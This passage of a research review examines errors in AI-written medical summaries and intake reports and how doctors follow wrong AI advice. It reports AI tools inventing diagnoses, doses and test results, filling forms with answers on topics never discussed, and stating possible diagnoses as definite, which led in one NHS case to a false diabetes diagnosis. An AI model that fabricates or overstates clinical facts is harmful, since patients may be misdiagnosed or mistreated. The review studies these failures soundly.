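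One of the five concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. According to the physician's comment, the summary changed the cardiology note's "severe" to "moderate". Kahl and colleagues describe the opposite change in their discussion. The physician's comment is the better evidence, and the error it describes is more dangerous, because a doctor who reads "moderate" may put off treatment that the patient needs now.

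Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) takes its headline figure from a later evaluation of an Epic tool, a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues dated 31 August 2026. They studied summaries in a seven-hospital system, using an automated detector that split 671 summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79% of the statements as fabricated. That figure is a share of statements, not summaries, and amounts to about seven flagged statements in an average summary of 60. The detector agreed with physicians on about 97% of statements, but that check covered only five summaries.

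The same evaluation found that the tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning, so two doctors who open the same record could read different accounts of the patient's history.

### What counts as an error

Published fabrication rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The rates differ partly because studies count different things. The 1.47% comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study linked to the scribe company Tortus AI. It is the share of sentences that were fabricated, about 191 of the 12,999 in 450 notes written from consultations. If no note had more than one, 42% of the notes contained a fabrication, the same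 share as in San Francisco, but the share was much lower if the fabricated sentences clustered in a few notes.

The reviewer's strictness matters even more. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three scribes, which produced 565 notes. These consultations resemble an intake chat more than a hospital record does, because the software has to turn a conversation into a history. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. The same model and one from another company then reviewed the candidates, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 31.3% of notes still had at least one error. The scribes had no patient record to consult. A record might have prevented invented names, sexes and dates, and excluding those errors lowers the figure to 24.8%.

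Fox and colleagues then took 115 of the notes and changed only the instructions to one reviewing model. The model found errors in 27.8% of the notes when told to reject whatever it could, and in 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing.

Neither number is the true rate, but the strict one may be too low. Two clinicians looked at 13 candidate errors that the strict review had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real. They also accepted nearly everything else they saw, so they may have been easy to persuade. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, also found that 32% of the 141 who used an AI scribe said errors occurred often or always.

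The standard also affects which kind of error looks most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits of scribes and AI-written notes, but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' count. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and a reviewer told to reject will usually find a reason to. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in an earlier study that also counted notes rather than errors. Missing information probably does outnumber fabrication for most tools, but clinics have little reason to rely on the exact ratio.

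### Lost doubt, and mistakes already in the answers

An audit that checks only for invented or missing facts can pass a summary that presents a possible diagnosis as definite. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested for this in *Possible or Definite?* by marking 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" or "cannot exclude" in 1,200 extracts from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Three language models rewrote the extracts, either as a handover for another clinician or in plain language for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and made about two in five of the marked statements definite. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty did not fully prevent the problem.

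All three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) are small or inexpensive ones from 2025, so the best current models may do better. The hedges also came from doctors, who use a fairly fixed set of phrases. Patients write "sort of" or "I think so", and the benchmark doesn't show whether models would keep these hedges more or less often than doctors' hedges.

No one seems to have published how often a patient's theory is recorded as a finding. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, describe how this could happen even when a doctor writes the note. A patient keeps asking whether a cancer has come back, so the doctor writes that recurrence is unlikely, mainly to warn colleagues that the subject will come up. A model could read this as a diagnosis still under consideration. An intake tool is more prone to this error because its source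 text is full of patients' theories. Fox and colleagues found a related error in which a temperature that a patient had taken at home appeared among the clinic's own measurements, garbled to 13.7°C.

A summary can also faithfully repeat errors in its source. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had medical students act out five scripted visits between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician. The student playing the interpreter deliberately made 20 errors. Two commercial AI scribes copied 11 and 12 of them into their notes. They did worst with the patient's side of the conversation, copying eight and ten of the ten errors there.

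In one scene, the patient said they didn't hear well and sometimes had ringing in the right ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", so the interpreter's omission became a false denial in the note. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as a copied error, though it could equally count as a fabrication. Treating such cases as fabrications lowers the totals to 9 and 11.

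The scribes could hear both languages, and one of them sometimes recovered what the interpreter had lost, such as a child's wheezing. An intake tool that translates the answers and then summarises only the translation cannot recover what the translation left out. An auditor who compares its summary with the translated transcript will mark the copied mistake as correct. Likewise, if a patient types the wrong drug name and the summary repeats it, an auditor who checks the summary against the patient's answers will mark it as correct. The percentages are very rough because they come from five scenarios and two products, both tested in August 2025.

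### Summaries of intake interviews

In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues at Johns Hopkins ran one of the few tests that start from an intake interview. Clinicians and GPT-4o each interviewed simulated psychiatric patients by text. The clinicians then filled in a form about the patient's family history, living situation, substance use and similar facts, and GPT-4o filled in the same form from the transcripts of its own interviews. The form offered "unclear or not addressed" as an answer.

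GPT-4o recovered 88.0% of the relevant facts, and the clinicians recovered 38.9%. But GPT-4o also gave answers more often on subjects that had never come up in the interview (56.8% against 27.8%). It marked 22% of items as unclear, while the clinicians left half open. It was also less likely to establish the details of a safety concern, such as a risk of self-harm (33.3% against 66.7%).

This is the "denies shortness of breath" error measured where it arises, and it shows why a clinic shouldn't judge an intake tool by how complete its reports look. A form with every box filled contains more true facts and more guesses, and the doctor can't tell which are which. But these results come from only six clinician sessions and ten GPT-4o runs on two patient cases. The clinicians also had only 20 minutes for an interview that routinely takes them more than an hour, so the 38.9% figure doesn't show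 how much they would normally find out.

Ananda Rao and colleagues also started from intake conversations when they evaluated PCP-Bot. Ten physicians rated its 30 summaries at about 4 out of 5 for usefulness, relevance and readability, and 3.88 for comprehensiveness. The more the simulated patients talked, the less relevant the physicians found the summary. The abstract also gives a mean "hallucination rate" of 0.51, but without a unit, so it can't be compared with the percentages from other studies.

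A doctor would not necessarily write a better summary. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) used 70 simulated patient records written by seven general practitioners. GPT-4 and a doctor from the group who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words. Three other doctors scored each summary without knowing who wrote it. The doctors' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's averaged 7.00. Raters noted 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's, and they thought GPT-4 was less likely to omit something important.

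Raters agreed that a summary was free of superfluous detail in 91.9% of cases for the doctors and 40.5% for GPT-4. They could also tell whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written a summary about nine times in ten, so their opinions of AI may have affected the scores. The one statement they labelled a fabrication was plausible. GPT-4 wrote that a patient's dose of a diabetes drug was raised because of worsening control, when it was raised because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. A doctor who read that would think the diabetes was getting worse.

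### When a false summary enters the record

The best-documented case of a false AI summary leading to further care comes from London, and it began with a document sent to a general practice, not an intake chat. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, though he didn't have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes together.

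One man obtained his full medical record and traced a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes to an AI-generated summary marked as the work of Annie, a tool made by Anima Health. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary described chest pain and breathlessness from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed doses of drugs he had never taken and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

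This fabrication was unusually easy to spot, and a member of staff noticed it. According to an NHS representative, the staff member began correcting the summary, got distracted and saved the original version by mistake. The NHS called it a one-off human error. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such mistakes are fairly inevitable when the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both descriptions fit the facts. Nolan inferred the link between the entry and the invitation. The inference is strong because nothing else in the man's history explains why a diabetes service would write to him.

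A false entry can also cause errors in the next software that reads the record. If "history of acid reflux" goes into the woman's notes, the tool that prepares her next visit may treat it as an established diagnosis. Liu and colleagues tested this using the records of 300 hospital admissions that predate language models. They had one model add an unsupported diagnosis to a note, worded as a possibility, and had others summarise the whole record. Their main summarising model, Gemma-4-26B, repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

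At most 0.6% of the summaries stated the possible diagnosis as confirmed. This is far better than Du and colleagues' results on lost uncertainty, perhaps because the models were newer or the planted hedges were more explicit. Standard scores of summary quality didn't detectably change, so a hospital monitoring only those scores would have missed the problem.

A doctor on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 carried over into the new summary. The doctor thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care.

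## Why doctors follow wrong advice that arrives early

Doctors who see wrong suggestions make more diagnostic mistakes than doctors who see correct ones, even after training in how to judge AI output. The evidence on why is weaker. A doctor may stick to a first impression, check less because a computer has already looked at the case, or ask only the questions that the suggestion brings to mind. To choose a remedy, clinics need to know which of these is happening.

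### Three ways to arrive at reflux

Suppose the intake report on the woman with angina puts reflux first, and her doctor diagnoses reflux.

The doctor may have anchored on the report. The woman mentions the hill during the visit, which should change the diagnosis, but the doctor gives it too little weight and decides that walking on a full stomach would bring up acid.

Automation bias leads to errors because doctors check less. The doctor assumes the software has already checked for heart problems, and so doesn't open the transcript or run through the dangerous causes of chest pain. The idea comes from aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have. Reading a history instead of taking one may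 make this worse. People remember what they produce better than what they read, and AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may recall less about a patient when software writes the notes. A doctor who barely remembers the report is unlikely to notice when the patient contradicts it.

A doctor can avoid both of these mistakes and still go wrong through narrowed questioning. The doctor asks only questions that fit reflux, so no one mentions the hill, though hearing about it would have made the doctor suspect angina.

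To tell these processes apart, researchers could give doctors the same wrong suggestion and change one condition at a time.

| Process | What researchers would change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Whether the suggestion comes before or after the doctor's own first impression | More wrong diagnoses when it comes first, whether a nurse or software wrote it |
| Reduced checking | Whether the doctor believes software or a nurse wrote it | More wrong diagnoses, and fewer looks at the transcript, when the doctor believes it was software |
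| Narrowed questioning | Whether the doctor has all the facts or must ask a patient for them | More wrong diagnoses when the doctor must ask, most of which the doctor corrects on learning the missing facts |

The results would rarely be this clear, because the processes can occur together. For example, a doctor who trusts the software may also ask narrower questions. None of the main trials of wrong diagnostic advice includes all three changes, so at least two explanations remain possible for each trial's results.

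### When the triage note mentions heart failure

Long before software wrote any notes, doctors were reading other people's notes before seeing patients, and those notes seem to influence them too. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018, all by patients with congestive heart failure who came in short of breath. In congestive heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in the lungs. This can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal clot in the lungs.

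Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits the nurse mentioned heart failure, for example by writing "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath/congestive heart failure) instead of just "SOB". Ly and colleagues compared these visits with the rest, adjusting for age, risk factors for clots, signs of heart failure severity, and other differences. They also adjusted for the individual doctor, so in effect they compared visits to the same doctor.

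| Adjusted result | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had a blood test commonly used for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Lung clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Lung clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested about a third fewer patients for clots when the note mentioned heart failure, a difference of 4.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 5.7). About the same share of patients were found to have a clot within 30 days with or without that mention, so Ly and colleagues conclude that it delayed the diagnosis.

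The evidence that doctors ordered fewer tests is much stronger than the evidence that they diagnosed clots late. Heart failure appeared in the notes of about 4,400 visits. Doctors found a clot during only about two of those visits, an unadjusted rate of 0.05%, and would have found about 11 at the rate seen in the other visits. Some of the clots found within 30 days may have formed after the visit, and the study doesn't show whether any delay harmed a patient.

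Nurses were more likely to mention heart failure for patients who had more previous hospital stays for it and fewer risk factors for clots. The results changed little after adjusting for these differences or comparing matched patients, but the data didn't include everything a doctor would notice, such as swollen legs or coughing up blood. According to JournalFeed, doctors also order some of the "clot tests" for other reasons.

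Another possible explanation is that the doctor is following the patient rather than the note. Someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. Ly and colleagues couldn't rule out this explanation.

A nurse wrote the notes, so trust in software can't explain these results. Doctors ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for clots. Narrowed questioning would produce this pattern if it applied to tests as well as questions, but so would anchoring. The notes were also accurate, since all the patients had heart failure and their records already contained the diagnosis. An intake report could therefore mislead a doctor without containing an error, by putting a true diagnosis where the doctor reads it first. Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis.

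### Planted errors and AI-trained physicians

Researchers who plant errors can randomly assign them to doctors, so differences between patients are less of a problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They first reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and later published it in *NEJM AI*. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual references. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

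*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case in which a recommendation was altered. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation suggested ALS, a usually fatal nerve disease, and cited results from a muscle test that did not appear in the case. A physician could have caught the mistake by looking for the test.

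Three assessors, who didn't know which recommendations a physician had received, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

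An individual error probably had an effect larger than 14 points. Only half the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, so if the error-free ones worked equally well in both groups, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Physicians also didn't have to look at the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% did.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. As Bihorac points out, it also can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. Narrowed questioning can't explain the result, since the physicians had all the facts in front of them and no patient to question. That leaves anchoring and reduced checking. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reliability cues that included a traffic-light rating for each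 case raised scores by 7.6 points. This doesn't separate the two explanations either, because a red light could make a physician check more carefully or abandon a first impression.

### Biased predictions and explanations that barely helped

A US trial led by Sarah Jabbour, published in *JAMA* in 2023, measured how accurately clinicians judged, without advice, whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's sudden breathing failure. Their accuracy before seeing any AI predictions was 73%, according to the summary in AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Standard AI predictions raised it, but systematically biased predictions, which erred in a consistent way, lowered it by a larger amount. Bihorac writes that the trial had 457 participants and that the biased predictions lowered their accuracy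 by 11.3 points, which would leave them right about 62% of the time.

Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. This recovered little of the lost accuracy, even though it should have helped them spot predictions based on the wrong parts of the image.

The trial didn't test written explanations, which intake software would be more likely to give. When the history is incomplete, a written explanation can be true and still omit something important. For example, "Reflux, because the pain follows meals" accurately states why the software chose reflux, and the pain does follow meals. But the explanation can't mention the hill, because that detail never reached the software. In the Pakistani case, the written reasoning was part of the error because it relied on an invented test.

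The largest drops come from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes it as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

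| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Jabbour measured the 11.3-point drop against no advice, whereas Dratsch measured these much larger drops against correct advice, so they include any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS ratings can also be a close call, so a suggestion probably has more influence there than on a choice between reflux and angina.

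### Counting right answers that advice overturned

Researchers can isolate the software's influence by counting negative consultations, in which someone starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to a wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) takes this measure from a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which found rates of 6% to 11% across several areas of medicine. Counting negative consultations is stricter than counting commission errors, which include cases where a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion but never had the right answer.

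Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate, which they credit to Lyell and Coiera (2017), that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so if 20 in 100 decisions would have been wrong without it, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

In one experiment, 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system. An answer counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value, because one type of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

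In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the participant crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one, a negative consultation rate of about 7% (38 of 560). Yet the AI brought the estimates closer to the true values on average. Without a time limit, for example, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A hospital that monitored only the average error would have seen an improvement and missed that participants who switched to agree with the AI gave up more right answers than wrong ones.

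The 7% figure could understate or overstate the effect of wrong advice. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have caused a negative consultation. The rate would be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the participant had started out right. But no group repeated the task without AI, and estimates of this kind vary a good deal, so some of the 38 might have changed from right to wrong on a second look anyway.

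This measure is also hard to use on automated intake, because a doctor who reads the report before meeting the patient has no independent first answer. If the report keeps the doctor from thinking of angina, the doctor never forms a right answer that the report could overturn, so the count stays at zero.

For numerical judgements, researchers can measure how far advice moves a person:

> weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

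The weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0 and adopting it completely gives 1, so someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the participant's own. They cite a similar figure, 0.54, from a study of general practitioners who judged cancer risk with AI help. By comparison, people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice.

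Giving advice about half the weight isn't necessarily a bias, because averaging two equally good estimates is sensible if their errors are independent. It becomes a problem when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement. In those cases, participants gave the AI's advice less weight, but they still gave it some. They had no sure way of knowing which cases these were, so even a careful person would have moved partway toward the advice. The measure could work for an intake tool's urgency levels, which have an order, but not for diagnoses such as reflux and angina, which have no halfway point between them.

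### Experience, workload and trust

Goddard and colleagues list inexperience, a heavy mental workload and trust in the system among the possible causes of automation bias. The evidence is most consistent for inexperience. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of professional experience. The mammogram results show a similar pattern, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced staff may also make too little use of correct advice.

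The evidence on workload is mixed. Half the images in the pathology experiment came with a ten-second countdown. Negative consultations occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. The weight on the AI's estimate also rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. With only 19 cases in each group, the larger errors could be due to chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients still waiting.

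Trust is harder to study because it is both a cause and an effect. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but seeing the AI agree with them may have made them confident. On average, participants' confidence rose when they had the AI's help. An intake report may therefore make a doctor feel sure even if the doctor hasn't checked anything.

### When the doctor and the software make the same mistake

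Clinics often present the doctor as a second check on the software, but this check is weaker when the doctor adopts the software's wrong answers. Suppose the software and a doctor working alone are each wrong in 20 of 100 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about four cases. A doctor who notices every disagreement and always settles it correctly could catch the other 16 software errors. If the doctor instead adopts half of the software's wrong answers, at least ten errors will get through.

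The doctor and the software can make the same mistake even if the doctor never sees the software's list. A patient who says "heartburn", for example, steers both toward reflux. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, summarises the argument, from a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper, that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. That paper is probably the 2026 review, also cited by Bihorac, in which W. Michael Brode recommends that doctors form their own assessment before consulting AI.

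### Would this happen in a clinic?

The trials included many deliberate errors. Three of six recommendations were wrong in Pakistan, and 12 of 40 in the main set of mammograms. A clinic would probably stop using a product that made so many mistakes, but error rates in intake may not be much lower. The chatbots in Bean's experiment failed to mention any relevant condition in about three in ten conversations with members of the public.

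A lower error rate would reduce the total harm. If each flawed recommendation lowers a score by 28 points, as the Pakistani figures suggest, one flawed case in 20 would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. But this assumes that doctors are as likely to follow an error when errors are rare as when they are common. They may be more likely to, because a long run of good advice gives them less reason to check. Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions for this reason, though they had no comparison group without them. However, in an experiment cited in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis*, a review of AI and Alzheimer's disease, the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions didn't affect how readily they accepted later ones.

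Doctors also follow errors that arise in ordinary practice. Electrocardiogram machines print an automatic reading of the heart's rhythm, and *Black Box Warning* cites a study of readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. This is some of the best evidence that the problem extends beyond experiments, although a short machine reading is simpler advice than an intake report.

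Most of the trials also use written cases, which *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes as a limitation of randomised research on AI diagnosis in general. Written cases could exaggerate the problem, because a careless answer harms no real patient and no patient is there to correct a mistake. They could also understate it. The physicians in Pakistan had the antibody result that contradicted the planted diagnosis, but a doctor in a clinic who already believed the report might never have ordered that test.

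One trial in working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received reports from an intake chatbot and those of doctors who didn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison didn't separate wrong reports from right ones, and most may have been right. A few doctors could have followed a few wrong reports without producing a detectable difference overall.

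## Experiments with automated histories and suggested diagnoses

Most experiments on wrong advice have used medical images or complete written cases. A few have tested the histories and differential lists that automated intake produces, but only one, a small Japanese trial, separated the effect of the list from that of the history. On average, the list barely changed how often doctors made the correct diagnosis, though it may have helped when it contained that diagnosis and done harm when it didn't.

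### The Japanese trial

Harada and colleagues ran the trial at Dokkyo Medical University in January 2021. The 22 physicians were five interns in their first two years after graduation, eight residents in specialist training and nine fully trained attending physicians. The cases came from real patients who had used an intake system at Nagano Chuo, another hospital. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a later study with cases from the same hospital, describes the system, AI Monshin. The patient describes the problem on a tablet and answers about 20 questions, which the software chooses based on earlier answers. The software then writes a history in medical terms and lists ten possible diagnoses. More than 1,400 medical facilities in Japan use AI Monshin.

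Harada and colleagues chose 16 patients whom the hospital had admitted within 24 hours of their visit, so none had a trivial complaint. Every physician read each patient's vital signs and the history the software had written. A random half also saw the ten suggested diagnoses. All the physicians had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as right if any of them was correct.

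Eight of the 16 lists did not include the right diagnosis. The researchers set that proportion deliberately, but the software itself made the mistakes. For a 73-year-old woman with a fever and a cough, the list left out her actual diagnosis, pneumonia. For a 68-year-old man with a cough, diarrhoea and a poor appetite, it left out a recent heart attack. When the right diagnosis was on the list, it came first in four cases and between fourth and ninth in the other four.

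Physicians who saw the list were right in 57.4% of cases, and those who didn't were right in 56.3%.

### How an average can hide gains and losses

Splitting the Japanese results by whether the list contained the right diagnosis suggests that the list corrected some wrong answers and spoiled roughly as many right ones, leaving the average about the same as without it.

| Software's list | Right answers with the list | Right answers without the list | Difference |
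|---|---|---|---|
| Held the right diagnosis | 74 of 88 (84.1%) | 64 of 88 (72.7%) | +10 |
| Lacked the right diagnosis | 27 of 88 (30.7%) | 34 of 88 (38.6%) | −7 |
| All cases | 101 of 176 (57.4%) | 99 of 176 (56.3%) | +2 |

Neither the gain nor the loss was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and p = 0.34), so chance could explain both. The 95% confidence interval for the overall result runs from a loss of 9.8 percentage points to a gain of 12.1, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats 352 answers from 22 people as independent.

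Physicians who worked without the list were right about 73% of the time when the unseen list included the correct diagnosis and only 39% of the time when it didn't. The list can't have caused that gap, so the cases it missed must have been harder for the physicians as well. Harada and colleagues report that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 7.68 times as high when the list included it, and they conclude that improving the software's accuracy is critical to improving physicians' accuracy. But that figure combines physicians who saw the list with those who didn't, so much of it reflects how hard the cases were. The increase in the gap, from about 35 percentage points without the list to about 53 with it, is a better guide to the list's influence.

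### Counting the errors

In the group with the list, 26 of 176 answers (14.8%) were commission errors, containing only wrong diagnoses from the list. Omission errors, in which the physician overlooked a correct diagnosis on the list, made up 14 of 88 answers (15.9%). The second total is smaller because it includes only answers for which the list contained the correct diagnosis.

The 40 errors can't all be attributed to the list. The 14 omission errors are all the wrong answers, whatever the cause, in cases where the list included the correct diagnosis. Physicians without the list missed the same diagnoses 23 or 24 times, so the list probably prevented more of these misses than it caused. The commission errors are harder to interpret because the trial gives no matching count for physicians who didn't see the list.

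The three interns who saw the list made 12 of the 26 commission errors. They made these errors in 25% of their answers, compared with 12.5% for residents and 9.4% for attending physicians. Interns were also the only group whose accuracy was much higher with the list (47.9%, compared with 37.5% without it). It would explain both results if interns relied on the list more. But the comparison group had only two interns, so one unusually good or bad intern could have produced the difference in accuracy.

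### How often the list has to be right

A clinic deciding whether to show doctors the list would want to know how accurate the list must be to do more good than harm. Suppose the differences in the table are real. A list that holds the right diagnosis then adds ten right answers in every 88, and a list that lacks it removes seven. If *p* is the share of cases in which the list holds the right diagnosis, the gains and losses cancel out when:

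> 10 × *p* = 7 × (1 − *p*), so *p* = 7 ÷ 17, or about 41%

Above 41%, showing the list would raise average accuracy. Below it, the clinic would do better to withhold the list.

The published numbers contain a small inconsistency that affects this result. The subtotals for physicians without the list, 64 and 34, add up to 98, but the stated total is 99. The paper also reports 139 right answers across both groups when the list held the diagnosis. Physicians who saw the list gave 74 of those, which leaves 65, so the 64 is probably an error. Using 65 reduces the gain from ten answers to nine and raises the break-even point to 7 ÷ 16, or about 44%.

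This calculation is an illustration. Chance could easily have produced a gain of seven answers and a loss of ten, which would put the break-even point at 59%, and no clinic should use either percentage as a threshold. The calculation also treats every diagnosis as equally important. A list that helped doctors recognise colitis but made them miss heart attacks could pass the test and still be dangerous.

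It still illustrates how small the benefit of a fairly good list might be. With these figures, a list that included the right diagnosis in 70% of cases would raise accuracy by only about five percentage points, because lower accuracy in the other 30% would cancel part of the gain.

### How much the list changed what physicians wrote

Accuracy changes only when the list turns a wrong diagnosis into a right one or the reverse, so it misses some of the list's influence. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) went back to the physicians' 975 diagnoses and counted how many appeared on the software's lists. Among physicians who saw the list, 70.2% of diagnoses matched it. Among those who didn't, 55.1% matched, since anyone who reads about a cough and a fever will think of some of the same diseases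 as the software. The difference of about 15 percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the list's influence than the 70.2%.

When the list lacked the right diagnosis, 56.1% of the diagnoses from physicians who had seen it still matched an entry on it, compared with 39.9% from physicians who hadn't. These matches were all wrong, and physicians with the list made 137 of them, while the others made 99. Yet the list group had only seven fewer right answers, so most of the 38 extra matches presumably replaced other wrong diagnoses or filled spaces that would have stayed empty. The list also raised matches more among physicians' third choices (18.6 points) than among their first choices (10.2 points). An experiment that counts an answer as right if any of three diagnoses is correct will therefore miss much of the list's influence. Some of that influence could matter in a clinic, where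 a doctor may order a test to rule out a third possibility.

The list influenced less experienced physicians more.

| Experience | Diagnoses matching the list, with the list | Diagnoses matching the list, without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 79.3% | 52.5% | 26.8 points |
| Residents | 69.9% | 54.6% | 15.3 points |
| Attending physicians | 63.7% | 56.4% | 7.3 points (not significant) |

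Most interns said they looked at the list soon after reading the case and then came up with their diagnoses. Most residents and attending physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses first and then checked the list. The people who saw the suggestions before forming their own diagnoses followed them most, as anchoring would predict.

But interns also know less medicine, which gives them a reason to rely on the list whenever they read it. The residents' results suggest that order isn't the whole explanation. Most residents, like most attending physicians, thought about the case before reading the list, but the list changed the residents' answers about twice as much. The researchers also didn't assign the order. They chose this outcome after the trial and relied on physicians' own accounts of what they did, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reading order, though it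 is a good reason to run an experiment.

Some physicians said they had sensed that certain lists were wrong. The figures partly support them, because the diagnoses of physicians who saw the list matched it far less often when it lacked the right diagnosis (56.1% against 84.1%). But matches also fell among physicians who never saw a list, from 70.9% to 39.9%. Physicians who saw the list may have noticed that a suggestion didn't fit, or they may simply have thought of other diseases, as their colleagues did without a list.

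### Comparing an intake report with no report

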